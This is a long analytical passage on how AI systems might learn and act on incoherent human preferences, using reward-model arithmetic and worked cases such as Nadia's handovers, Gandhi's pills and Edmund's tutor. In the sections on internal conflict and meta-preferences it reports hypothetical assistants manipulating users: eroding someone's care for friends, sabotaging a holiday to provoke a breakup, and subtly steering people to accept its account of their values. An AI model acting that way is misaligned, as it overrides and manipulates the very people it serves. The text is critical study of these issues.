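Armstrong describes a case where the way an AI raises a question could determine what a person ends up wanting. The person wants to survive the coming year, and will want this every year, but does not want to live longer than a century. They would like these two preferences to become compatible eventually. The AI can predict that this will not happen on its own, because the person will never want to die in the coming year.

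The AI can prompt the person to reflect in a way that removes the wish not to live past a hundred, or in a way that eventually removes the wish to survive each year, so that the person dies within the century. Armstrong argues that a learning algorithm can't determine this person's preferences from such information alone. The AI would also need principles for resolving the conflict between the two wishes, and it can't simply learn those from the person's behaviour.

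In a similar example about the Repugnant Conclusion, Armstrong calls the two ways of raising the issue "differential" (bit by bit) and "integral" (as a whole). To raise the length of a life differentially, an AI would ask whether the person would rather live to 101 than to 100, then to 102 than to 101, and so on. To raise it integrally, the AI would ask whether they want to live to 300. The person may say yes to every differential question and no to the integral one, and whichever the AI dwells on could change their mind about the other.

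Whoever sets the order of questions has the same kind of power over Tversky's employer. If the employer compares X with Y first and then compares the winner with Z, Z gets the job. With the same preferences, X gets the job if the employer starts with Y and Z, and Y gets it if the employer starts with X and Z.

The experiments support seeing the whole when the steps hide a loss that the person would recognise, because the wider view supplies a fact they were missing. The car buyer overlooks several small sums until he adds them up and finds that he has spent $504. The shopper discovers that he could have had two more pairs of fruit, and the person pressing buttons learns that pressing A lowers all the later payments.

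The person in Armstrong's example can have all the facts. At 99, they can know that wanting one more year every year will take them past a hundred. When they say they don't want to live that long, they can know that they will want to survive when the time comes. The broad question may also distort their judgment. When they think about living to 300, they may picture 200 years of frailty, or treat all those years as if they had to live through them at once.

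Each way of asking also brings to mind reasons that people tend to overlook when asked the other way. Someone deciding whether to live another year may think of a granddaughter's wedding in the spring, which they would hardly consider when asked about living to 300. Someone thinking about a whole life may believe that it should end and make room for other people. That belief gives little guidance about any particular year, because one more year never seems to make a life too long. Neither question should automatically take priority, and an AI that asks only one favours one of the person's preferences without knowing which matters more to them.

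Asking about ten or thirty extra years could show where the person's answer changes and why. If they refuse thirty years because they expect to be ill, better information about their health might resolve the conflict. If they refuse because they want their life to have an end, a medical forecast won't help, and they will have to decide how much having an end matters to them compared with what they would miss.

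An AI might instead favour survival because death can't be reversed, and a living person can still choose it later. That is a good reason to wait a year if the person is unsure, but it will be just as good next year and every year after. An AI that always followed it would in effect have chosen to ask the question one year at a time.

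## What a preference-learning system concludes from such choices

To act on Nadia's answers, an assistant must first turn them into a goal. For chatbots, developers usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns scores that match their choices, and further training steers the chatbot towards responses with high scores. Suppose an assistant learns what Nadia wants the same way, with her eleven states in place of the responses.

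### Ten small preferences add up to a large one

Reward models normally rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If states i and j have scores s(i) and s(j), the chance that Nadia picks j over i is

P(j over i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(j) − s(i))).

If two options have equal scores, the predicted probability of choosing either one is 50%. If one option leads by 1 point, the probability of choosing it is 73%, and if it leads by 2 points, the probability is 88%. The lead is the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding leads multiplies the odds.

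People don't always give the same answer, so suppose Nadia accepts each handover 60% of the time but picks state 10 over state 0 only 5% of the time when the assistant asks her directly. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a score difference of 0.405. If the assistant has asked only about steps, each state scores 0.405 higher than the one before it, and state 10 scores 4.05 higher than state 0. The odds in favour of state 10 are then 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives a 98% probability that Nadia will choose it over state 0.

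The prediction is wrong by 93 percentage points, even though the scores fit every answer the assistant has collected. Asking the same ten questions again would make the assistant more confident in the same wrong prediction.

### The mix of questions decides the winner

Once the assistant adds the direct comparison, no scores can match all the answers. The fitting procedure then finds the scores that make the answers most probable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the best fit, each option wins as often on average as it did in the data.

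Suppose the assistant asks about each step n times for every direct comparison. State 10 then meets state 9 n times and state 0 once, and it wins 0.6n + 0.05 of these comparisons on average. If all the states had the same score, it would win half of them, or 0.5n + 0.5. The two amounts are equal when n is 4.5. The best fit puts state 0 at the top and state 10 at the bottom when n is below 4.5, and reverses the order when n is above it.

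| Questions about each step per direct comparison | Predicted acceptance of a step | Predicted choice of 10 over 0 | Top state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 18.7% | 0 |
| 4 | 49.6% | 46.4% | 0 |
| 5 | 50.3% | 53.3% | 10 |
| 20 | 55.7% | 90.8% | 10 |
| 100 | 59.1% | 97.5% | 10 |

With these data, the highest score is always at state 0 or state 10. State 4 wins 60% of its comparisons with state 3 and loses 60% of its comparisons with state 5, so it wins half overall, whatever the mix. The same is true of every state from 1 to 9, so the scores run in a straight line from state 0 to state 10.

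A middle state could win if Nadia liked the early handovers more than the late ones. Suppose she accepts each of the first five 68% of the time and each of the last five 52% of the time. State 5 then wins if the assistant asks 4.5 questions about each step per direct comparison. But if all the steps look alike, the assistant has to compare states further apart. Suppose Nadia picks state 5 over state 0 70% of the time and over state 10 90% of the time, and the assistant asks each of these questions as often as it makes the direct comparison. State 5 then wins unless the assistant asks about each step more than about ten times as often.

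The second stage of RLHF can turn a small difference in score into a near-certain choice. In the standard version, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly high scores count. Suppose β is 50 and the assistant was equally likely to choose state 0 or state 10 before training. With four questions about each step per direct comparison, it ends up favouring state 0 by more than 1,000 to 1. With five, it favours state 10 by more than 700 to 1, even though Nadia's preferences are the same.

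The result also changes if developers keep only the majority answer to each question, as Halpern and colleagues note many do. An acceptance rate of 60% then counts as 100%, and a rate of 5% counts as zero. For Nadia, this lowers the threshold from 4.5 questions about each step to 1, because her weak preferences for the steps count as much as her strong preference against the destination.

### Missing pairs and near copies

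*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows that the winner can also depend on which comparison is missing. Its example has the same cycle as the household of Ben, Carla and Dev, where majorities prefer state 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 0 to 2. If the data omit the comparison between 0 and 2, state 2 gets the highest fitted score. If they omit the one between 0 and 1, state 0 wins, and if they omit the one between 1 and 2, state 1 wins.

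Asking about every pair equally often removes this problem. Bradley–Terry then gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of votes against the others. The household's three states all tie, which seems fair. But Halpern and colleagues point out that this method is sensitive to near copies of an option. Suppose the assistant lists state 2 twice, once with the messages going out in the morning and once in the evening, and nobody in the household cares which.

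| State | Average share of votes without the copy | With a copy of state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 44% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |

State 0 now wins because its victory over state 2 is counted twice. Language models easily produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the data can affect which answer a reward model scores highest.

### Checking the data for cycles

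Developers could look for cycles before fitting any scores. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which describes a large dataset of preferences between long answers, tests AI judges for three-way cycles and reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The test requires a comparison of every pair in a set of three answers. Nadia's log would pass because it contains no set of three states in which she has compared every pair.

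Replacing people with AI judges would not remove the problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that the preferences of every model it tested are intransitive, even after accounting for random variation and prompt wording. People are inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports large inconsistencies in 136 of 683 cases (about 20%) in PRISM, a widely used collection of human ratings.

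Some developers correct the preference data before fitting a model to it. The system in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for cycles, compares them with a trusted reward model, and corrects or gives less weight to judgments that conflict with that model. It then fits Bradley–Terry scores. The curated labels matched people's judgments 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for labels from human annotators alone.

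These are real improvements, but the same procedure could go wrong with Nadia. If the trusted model had learned only from her answers about steps, the system would treat her rejection of state 10 as an error and correct it. It would then match ten of her eleven judgments (91%) and still take her to a state she rejects.

### Changing as few judgments as possible

A system could instead use a general rule to decide which judgments to drop. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* considers changing as few of a person's preferences as possible. The method represents each preference as an arrow between two options, removes the smallest set of arrows that breaks every cycle, and then completes the ranking.

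Dropping any one of Nadia's eleven judgments would be enough, as it was to stop a money pump, but the resulting rankings differ greatly.

| Judgment dropped | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 0 is better than 10 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 1 is better than 0 | 0, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 5 is better than 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 |
| 10 is better than 9 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 10 |

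Dropping the step from state k to state k + 1 makes k the best state and k + 1 the worst. In the third row, Nadia's life is best in state 4, where the assistant does four activities, and worst in state 5, where it also plans her meals. State 10, where it does everything, including planning her meals, is better than state 5. It is hard to believe that anyone has values like these.

A more plausible explanation is that several of the later handovers are bad for her. For example, she could have been wrong about the last four, so that her life gets better up to state 6 and worse after that. The method would reject this explanation because it changes four judgments instead of one. The method counts mistakes without weighing their size, so it favours a single enormous mistake over several moderate ones.

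The method also often fails to give a single answer. There are an average of 2.6 equally small repairs across all possible patterns of preference among three options, and 9.4 among five. In a sample of patterns with seven options, the average was about 36. Finding the repairs is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large set of preferences.

A commenter on an earlier version, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, wrote that such repairs should take account of people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Nadia might trust her view of a whole week in state 10 more than her reactions to single offers. That would rule out the first row of the table, but she would still have to choose among ten repairs.

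### Spreading the correction over the whole cycle

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* also considers HodgeRank, which adjusts every judgment slightly instead of dropping one. HodgeRank minimizes the sum of squared errors between the differences in the states' scores and the person's stated preferences. If each of Nadia's judgments counts equally, all eleven states tie.

The states no longer tie if HodgeRank uses the strength of her preferences. In log-odds, her preference for each step is +0.405, and her preference for state 0 over state 10 is 2.94. These add up to 7.0 around the cycle, whereas consistent scores would add up to zero. HodgeRank subtracts an equal share, about 0.64, from each of the eleven judgments. Every step then becomes slightly bad, at −0.23, so state 0 ranks highest.

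If HodgeRank weights each comparison by how often the assistant asked about it, it ranks state 10 highest only when the assistant asks about each step more than about 7.3 times for every direct comparison. The threshold for Bradley–Terry was 4.5. With six questions about each step for every direct comparison, the two methods therefore rank opposite ends of the series highest from the same answers.

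In *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent*, MichaelA and JustinShovelain (2020) suggest a similar correction for preferences over a continuous range of states. They picture a map with an arrow at each point, showing which way a person would like to move from there and how strongly. If the arrows all point uphill on some landscape, the height of the landscape is the person's utility function. If the arrows go round in circles, the field has a property called curl, and no landscape fits all the arrows.

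In their example, a buyer prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, which forms a loop on a map of weight and sportiness. They propose splitting the vector field of preferences into a part with no curl and a part that only rotates, then finding a utility function from the first part. They had not yet implemented this and were unsure how well it would work with many dimensions.

The method would not detect Nadia's problem. Her states lie along a line, and at every point she wants to move a little further towards state 10. A row of arrows pointing the same way has no curl, so the utility function would rise all the way to state 10. Her judgment about the destination compares two distant points, which no arrow at a single point can represent.

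In a comment on the post, Linda Linsefors questions whether a system should remove curl at all. If the points on the map are states of the world, a person may reasonably want to move in a circle or a spiral. If the points are entire histories, circular preferences are inconsistent, but then it is unclear what an arrow from one history to another would mean.

### Choosing a mixture

Nash learning from human feedback preserves the cycle in people's preferences instead of scoring each option. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the method first learns a model that predicts which of any two responses people prefer. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each propose a response and try to offer the one people prefer. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

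In the household's cycle, a player who always proposes the same state loses, because the other player can propose the state that beats it and win two votes out of three. In equilibrium, each player proposes each state a third of the time, which wins half the votes on average against any alternative. Pásztor and colleagues note that this solution, unlike the Bradley–Terry ranking, does not depend on which pairs the training data include.

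A mixture appeals for the household because Ben, Carla and Dev want different things, and each gets their favourite a third of the time. Nadia has nobody to share with. If the assistant picked her state at random each morning, she would not know whether to answer her friends' messages that day. If it picked once and kept that state, she could end up in state 10 permanently.

The equilibrium for Nadia's eleven states is even harder to defend. If the assistant treats every pair it hasn't asked about as evenly matched, the equilibrium gives each odd-numbered state a probability of 15.8% and each even-numbered state 3.5%. The assistant therefore puts her in an odd-numbered state 79% of the time. This pattern comes only from the arrangement of the comparisons in a loop, not from anything about her activities. A real preference model would estimate her preferences for the other 44 pairs, and the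 result would depend on those estimates.

Even for groups, the mixture can be unfair. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups of almost equal size that want different responses. Nash learning always chooses the response that the slightly larger group wants, just as RLHF does. When three groups' preferences form a cycle, the shares can be out of proportion to the groups' sizes. If 40% of people rank the options A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B, the equilibrium chooses A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, so the smallest group gets its favourite more often than the middle-sized group does.

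*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* presents Nash learning as a remedy for data that combine several people's preferences. In its example, each person's preferences are transitive, so the Bradley–Terry model would be valid for each person alone. This advice would help the household, but not Nadia if her own preferences form a cycle.

Pásztor and colleagues propose an alternative with less randomness. A "leader" responds first, and a "follower" sees that response and gives one that people would prefer. In their experiments, a preference model favoured the follower's responses over the leader's about 60% of the time.

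This suits a person who has a stable ranking and is looking for their favourite. In a symmetric three-way cycle, the follower shows them all three options within three attempts, whereas three random draws from the Nash mixture have a 70% chance of including their favourite. But the follower would lead Nadia round her cycle with nothing to make it stop, like the assistant that acted on each of her pairwise preferences.

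### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A system could keep the cyclic part of a person's preferences but store it separately from the ranking. Huang and colleagues do this by giving each response an ordinary score and a vector (a short list of numbers). The strength of a preference between two responses is the difference between their scores plus a second term, calculated from the two vectors, that can represent a cycle. They use a theorem showing that any pattern of preferences splits into these two parts in exactly one way if the cyclic part must average zero for each option.

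HodgeRank splits Nadia's answers similarly. Each step's value of +0.41 is the sum of −0.23 from the ranking and +0.64 from the cycle. Her preference for state 0 over state 10 has a value of 2.94, with 2.31 from the ranking and 0.64 from the cycle. Together, the ranking and the cycle fit both the steps and the destination exactly, which no single set of scores could do.

Huang and colleagues first tested their model on artificial data in which one response beat three others that formed a cycle. It learned which response was best, then the cycle, and reached almost 100% accuracy. A simpler version of an earlier model that represents everything with vectors failed to learn the cycle.

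The improvement was smaller on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

| Language model used | Bradley–Terry | Best result with vectors only | Scores and vectors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

They then used the preference models to train a chatbot. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, was 46.8% with their full method and 40.9% with Bradley–Terry scores and an existing training method. The full method starts with the ranking alone and gradually adds the cyclic part, so some of the gain may come from this schedule.

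These results don't establish that the gains come from representing real cycles. The vectors should average zero if they capture only cycles, but in one trained model the averages were 0.13 and −0.51. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ranking. The benchmarks also test only whether a system predicts preferences well or produces responses that judges like, not whether it can act appropriately for one person whose preferences form a cycle.

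For Nadia, the separation gives better predictions but no clear advice. Acting on the ranking alone would keep her in state 0, and that ranking still depends on which questions the assistant asked and how it weighted them. Acting on both parts gives the Nash mixture again, which Huang and colleagues' training method is designed to produce.

How much of a cycle a system detects also depends on how finely it describes the options. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove that a reward model can lose accuracy either because a coarse description treats different responses as the same or because a finer one reveals more cycles that no set of scores can fit.

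Suppose the assistant records only whether it runs more than half of Nadia's activities. It then can't tell states 0 to 5 apart, or states 6 to 10. Of the eleven comparisons, only the sixth handover and the direct comparison are still between states it can distinguish. If the assistant has asked both equally often, Nadia chooses the higher group 32.5% of the time on average. This removes the cycle, but the other nine handovers no longer change what the assistant records.

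Dong and colleagues tested descriptions with different levels of detail on artificial data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot responses. The total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail. That level is a sensible compromise for predicting choices, but a description too coarse to show a conflict in Nadia's preferences does not resolve the conflict.

### Liking a state or liking where it leads

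The systems so far have treated each answer as a judgment about the states themselves, but Nadia's answer may also depend on what she expects to happen next. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If the person enjoys vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If the person dislikes vegetables but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

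Suppose people compare single moves from the same starting point and judge each move by the total reward they expect to follow. A standard reward-learning method that assumes they care only about the move itself will provably learn each state's expected future reward instead of the state's own worth.

The example has three states. An agent waits in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, passes through an unpleasant intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward. It then returns to the ordinary state and waits again. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the average wait is 15 turns.

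| State | True reward | Reward the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The intermediate state gets a high score because people are pleased to see the agent there, on its way to the goal. An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay in that state forever, since moving on would mean another long wait. It then receives a true reward of −1 every turn, the worst possible average. A much smaller error would also keep the agent there. A learned reward of 2 for the intermediate state would be enough, even if the system learned the other two rewards correctly.

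Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, propose learning both the reward a person receives during the events they are judging and the reward they expect afterwards. In their example, an agent is looking for treasure on a grid. A person may want it to move left, away from the treasure, because they believe that if it leaves the grid on the left, it reappears on the right, next to the treasure. If they are wrong, a system that assumes their beliefs are correct will conclude that they value being on the left. The proposed system can attribute the choice to a mistaken expectation and still learn that they want the treasure.

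This could explain some records like Nadia's without any cycle in her values. Suppose she has a busy month ahead and expects to take all her activities back afterwards. She accepts all ten handovers because each saves her time when she needs it. When the assistant asks about state 10, she imagines living that way permanently and says no. A system that ignored her expectations would treat her choices as contradictory, when it could have learned from them that she wants help for a month and then her activities back.

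But Marklund and Van Roy assume that a reward function describes what the person wants from whole futures. If Nadia imagined every state as permanent and still gave the same eleven answers, her preferences between whole futures would form a cycle, and separating rewards from expectations would not remove it. The assistant can't distinguish these two cases using only her choices. It also needs information about how long she expected each arrangement to last.

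## Rules for an AI acting for such a person

If the assistant knew how long Nadia expected each arrangement to last, it could interpret her answers better. It would still have to decide which evidence to trust when her choices, her words and her later feelings conflict.

### When measures of value come apart

An AI can look for a person's values in what they choose (revealed preference), in what they say they want (stated preference), in what they regret, or in what they would want after the kind of reflection Yudkowsky described. Armstrong questions whether these methods measure the same thing. He thinks they roughly agree in everyday life, where a person who regrets a purchase will usually say so and avoid repeating it. He compares them to weather measurements in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature all change together there,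 so any one of them indicates the weather, but they stop agreeing on the first rainy day.

A powerful AI would take people into unfamiliar situations, and Armstrong wants it to, since a world without absolute poverty would be unfamiliar. If the measures conflict there, another measurement won't settle which to follow. He concludes that someone needs a theory of what human values are.

Nadia's handovers are a mild example. If she were choosing a time for a dental appointment, her choice, her words and her later feelings would probably agree. After ten handovers, her acceptances imply that she prefers state 10, but she says she rejects it. She will regret it if she misses writing to her friends, but not if the handovers have made her lose interest in them.

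Armstrong adds that each measure fails in ordinary situations too. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose in 1919, so their play was poor evidence of what baseball players want. People also watch films to frighten themselves, so their fear is poor evidence of what they want to avoid. We usually know when to discount such evidence, but we do it by intuition and don't always agree, so it is hard to turn that judgment into a rule for an AI.

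One reader thought idealised reflection was an exception, because people in ideal conditions would be trying to work out what really matters. Armstrong replied that we can already describe ways their reflection could go wrong, such as social pressure within the group, so its result can't define human values. The reader answered that the people reflecting could guard against any failure we can foresee. Armstrong feared that they would notice the problem only after they had changed themselves.

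### A person whose parts disagree

In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar describe the conflict as internal to the person. They model a person as having parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns those goals into action. Nadia might have one part whose goal is free time and another whose goal is to run her own life. The first would prevail when she considers a single handover, and the second when she considers state 10.

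An AI could serve whatever values this process produces. In one example, a person asks for help to be more productive at work, and the assistant does this by making them stop caring about friends, family, sport and art. An assistant that sought Nadia's approval could similarly weaken her interest in her friends.

The AI could instead serve the person's parts directly and find a better compromise between them than the person would. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who wants help choosing a holiday with a partner. After simulating years of inner dialogue, the AI concludes that this person secretly wants to separate, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

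Even a compromise that starts out fair can come to favor one side. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by Andrew Critch about an AI that serves several parties with different beliefs. If no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, the AI must over time give priority to the party whose beliefs best predict what it observes. Nadia's wish for free time comes with forecasts that the assistant can check, such as saving ninety minutes a week. Her wish to stay in charge comes with vaguer forecasts, so that wish could lose influence even if it matters just as much to her as before. Kulveit and Hadshar call this approach "somewhat cruel".

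They have no complete solution. They think extrapolated volition addresses the right problem but is far too vague to build. They also oppose leaving the problem to a later, more powerful AI, because present systems already serve people with conflicting goals and handle the conflict somehow, whether or not anyone chose how.

### Asking people which preferences they endorse

Armstrong suggests using people's preferences about their own preferences to decide what counts as bias. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he distinguishes factors people don't want affecting their decisions, such as prejudice or worry, from standards they want their decisions to meet, such as consistency over time. The AI starts with the preferences a person's choices reveal and removes a factor as bias only if the person considers it a bias.

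He lets higher levels overrule lower ones, which can restore a preference that looked like a mistake. Someone may want their choice between two desserts not to depend on what else is on the table. But they may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy, which makes their choice depend on the other slices. On reflection, they would approve of this exception.

Suppose Nadia says she doesn't want the small size of each offer to sway her. The assistant then gives less weight to her answers about steps and stops early. If she instead says she doesn't want nostalgia to sway her, the assistant gives less weight to her rejection of state 10 and continues. She might sincerely say both, and the assistant could influence which she says first by choosing what to ask.

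Armstrong recognises this danger and suggests that the AI learn from behaviour it cannot influence, such as the person's choices over the past year. Nadia's choices during a year without the assistant would show how often she wrote to her friends, but not what she would think of handovers she had never considered. In a later research plan, Armstrong restricts the AI to short questions that don't put people in unusual states of mind. He also gives preferences different weights, so that a vague wish to meet a formal standard need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

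The plan still leaves room for the AI to steer people. Armstrong expects people to resist a machine that tells them their true preferences, and he wondered whether a sufficiently safe AI should subtly manipulate them into accepting its account. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let them change their minds instead, since they would trust it less if they discovered the manipulation. The reader's alternative is much better for Nadia, who objects to state 10 because it leaves her too little say in her own life.

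Kulveit and Hadshar also doubt that higher-level preferences resolve the conflict, because a person's preferences at different levels could settle into several stable combinations. Nadia could come to value efficiency and approve of valuing it, or she could just as well come to value being involved in her own affairs and approve of that.

### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be an AI's target. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence about what matters to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works more like this than its usual description suggests. The people who compare chatbot responses are mostly judging how well each response meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than reporting what they would like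 for themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. The assistant could order Nadia's groceries this way, but it could not use the same scores to decide whether to answer her friends. If her preferences changed only because she learned more, it could act on the better-informed ones. But if her values changed, her later preferences might not be better informed than her earlier ones.

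One proposal is to base the norms for a general-purpose AI assistant on the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that a preference from one setting applies in another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral about which is best. It may put a person's values ahead of an immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people's values.

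An assistant could follow most of these norms without knowing which of Nadia's eleven judgments was mistaken. For instance, it could tell her that more offers were coming and stop pressing her to accept them. But the norms are less helpful when her values change, because they permit only "normatively acceptable" kinds of change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit it isn't obvious which kinds those are, and they want society to negotiate the standards. An assistant that puts Nadia's values ahead of her requests could also overrule her based on values it has wrongly attributed to her.

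### Six rules and four cases

More specific norms are easier to test. An AI acting for someone who accepts the steps and rejects the destination could follow any of these:

1. Follow each step that the person prefers.
2. Refuse any path whose destination the person rejects.
3. Show the projected path and seek fresh consent at widely spaced points.
4. Hold the person to a limit they set, with a procedure for revising it.
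5. Act only where the person's judgments agree, and leave the rest to them.
6. Keep earlier states recoverable.

Nadia, Alice and Gandhi serve as test cases. Suppose again that Nadia likes states 1 to 5 more than either end of the series, and states 6 to 9 less than state 0. She also prefers state 4 to every earlier state, and state 2 to state 5. In the figures used here for Alice, she does best at about setting 200 and has lost all her gains by setting 401.

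The fourth test is a case of real moral growth. Suppose Edmund, an English landowner in 1790 who defends the slave trade, discusses one moral question a month with an AI tutor. The first conversation convinces him that enslaved people suffer as he would. Later ones convince him that nobody may own another person and that the people he considered property should have the same rights as he does. The tenth convinces him that women should vote. All ten arguments are sound, but at the start he finds the last conclusion repellent.

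| Rule | Nadia | Alice | Gandhi | Edmund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each step | State 10 | Setting 1,000 | All 100 pills | All ten conversations |
| Refuse the path | State 0 | Setting 0 | No pills | No conversations |
| Show the path and ask again | State 4 or 5 | About 200, if the AI asks every 50 settings | No pills | Probably refuses to begin |
| Enforce a limit | State 4, if she chose it | The setting she chose, such as 200 | 5 pills, if his later wishes alone can't raise the limit | Stops at his limit until he meets a new reason |
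| Act where judgments agree | State 4, then she decides | About 200, then she decides | 5 pills, then he decides | The tutor answers questions but doesn't lead |
| Keep states recoverable | Can return from any state | Not possible under Quinn's rules | Could return but wouldn't want to | Could return but wouldn't want to |

An AI that follows each step needs to know only what the person prefers now. It never overrides a choice for the person's own good, so it isn't paternalistic in the usual sense. But whoever divides a change into offers can control where the person ends up. A company that wanted Nadia in state 10 would offer her the ten handovers one at a time. The rule works well for Edmund only because his tutor's arguments are sound, and he might have accepted ten clever fallacies just as readily.

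To refuse a path, the AI has to predict which offers will follow, whether the person will accept them, and what they would think of the result. Refusing protects Nadia, Alice and Gandhi from the worst outcomes but also denies them the early gains. It is paternalistic towards Nadia, who could have stopped at state 4, and it fails Edmund for the same reason that giving the first self a veto does. Anyone who wants to block a modest change can extend the predicted path until it reaches something the person hates.

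Under a milder version, the AI would refuse only states that the person ranks below the starting state. Nadia would then stop at state 5 and Gandhi after seven pills. Alice would continue to setting 401, where the pain cancels out the value of her $4,010,000. This version prevents a net loss, but it lets people give up everything they gained along the way.

### How far apart to ask

Asking about widely spaced settings makes losses easier to see, much as pricing the states from two baselines did. On Alice's figures, the first bad step lowers her total by only 0.01 points. If the AI asks her every 50 settings, she compares 200 with 250 and faces a loss of about 12 points, more than her first $10,000 was worth to her. But the settings can also be too far apart. If the AI asked only every 400 settings, she would accept the move from 0 to 400, because it leaves her 2 points ahead, and miss the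 201 points available at setting 200.

The spacing has a stranger effect on Gandhi. If he considers only the next group of pills, he refuses groups of eight or more. He accepts groups of seven or fewer, and so does each later version of him, so he ends up taking every pill. Showing him the whole path prevents this, because the original Gandhi sees that later versions of him will keep accepting. He takes no pills and gives up the $5 million he could have had by stopping at five.

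It is hard to decide what the tutor should show Edmund in advance. If the tutor tells him only that he will end up supporting votes for women, he will probably refuse to begin, as Yudkowsky's Greeks rejected a future with few glorious deaths. But explaining the reasons well enough for him to judge them would mean having the same conversations he is supposed to be deciding whether to have.

This rule requires the most foresight, because the AI must describe life several steps ahead accurately enough for someone to judge it. It leaves every decision to the person, so it is barely paternalistic. But the AI could still steer Nadia by making state 5 sound restful and state 10 sound lonely, or by asking for her consent just after she has spent an evening renewing insurance.

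### Limits, and who may change them

Enforcing a limit requires almost no prediction. If Nadia has chosen state 4, the assistant only has to decline the fifth handover. It is harder to design the procedure for revising the limit. A waiting period helps if she is tired or impatient, but it does little for Gandhi, whose values don't recover while he waits. If he could raise his limit by five pills after each month's wait, he would reach the bottom in nineteen months.

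Quinn's test for revising a plan is more useful here. Nadia expected to want state 5, so wanting it is no reason to raise the limit. If her mother falls ill and she has no time to plan meals, that is a new reason, and the assistant could take over the meals until things improve. Gandhi's fading pacifism was foreseeable, so it isn't a new reason. If Edmund set his limit at questions about slavery and then read an argument for women's rights that he had never considered, that argument would be a new reason.

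Someone still has to judge whether a reason is both new and good. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he would offer them as new evidence for watching more. If the assistant makes this judgment, it gains considerable power over Nadia, but if she makes it alone, the limit may not hold.

The limit is paternalistic towards the person who now wants to pass it, but less so than one the AI imposes, because the person chose it. That defence weakens as their values change. The assistant could also influence the limit when Nadia sets it, for example by suggesting eight handovers as a default. She may also be able to avoid the limit by asking a different assistant.

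### Agreement and the way back

An AI that acts only where judgments agree can take Nadia to state 4, since she prefers it to every earlier state. At the fifth handover her judgments conflict, because she prefers state 5 to state 4 but state 2 to state 5. The AI can point out the conflict and leave the decision to her. This respects her authority and requires no predictions, but it depends on asking enough questions. If the AI has asked only about steps, it finds no conflict and takes her to state 10.

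Leaving the rest to the person also protects them less than it seems to. After setting 200, Alice still gets an offer every week and may accept them all. Gandhi makes his next decision with 95% of his pacifism, and he will want another pill. The rule gives Edmund's tutor a modest role. Because Edmund and his later selves disagree, the tutor doesn't lead him towards their views, but he can ask it questions, read, and argue with other people. He may still change, though perhaps more slowly.

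To keep earlier states recoverable, the AI has to predict which losses will last. Nadia can get her passwords back in a minute, but friends who have stopped writing may not start again. The assistant could make a return easier by leaving her a few messages to answer herself and asking her to plan a meal now and then. She could also take an activity back for a fortnight to find out whether she had stopped liking it or had only forgotten what it was like.

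Alice would benefit even more if Quinn's rules let her turn the dial back by returning the payments for the settings she gave up. She could then live at settings 150, 200 and 250 for a month each and choose from experience, which Budolfson thinks she needs. But turning back also makes a money pump possible if Nadia's preferences are cyclic, so the assistant would have to keep a record of her earlier rounds and remind her of them.

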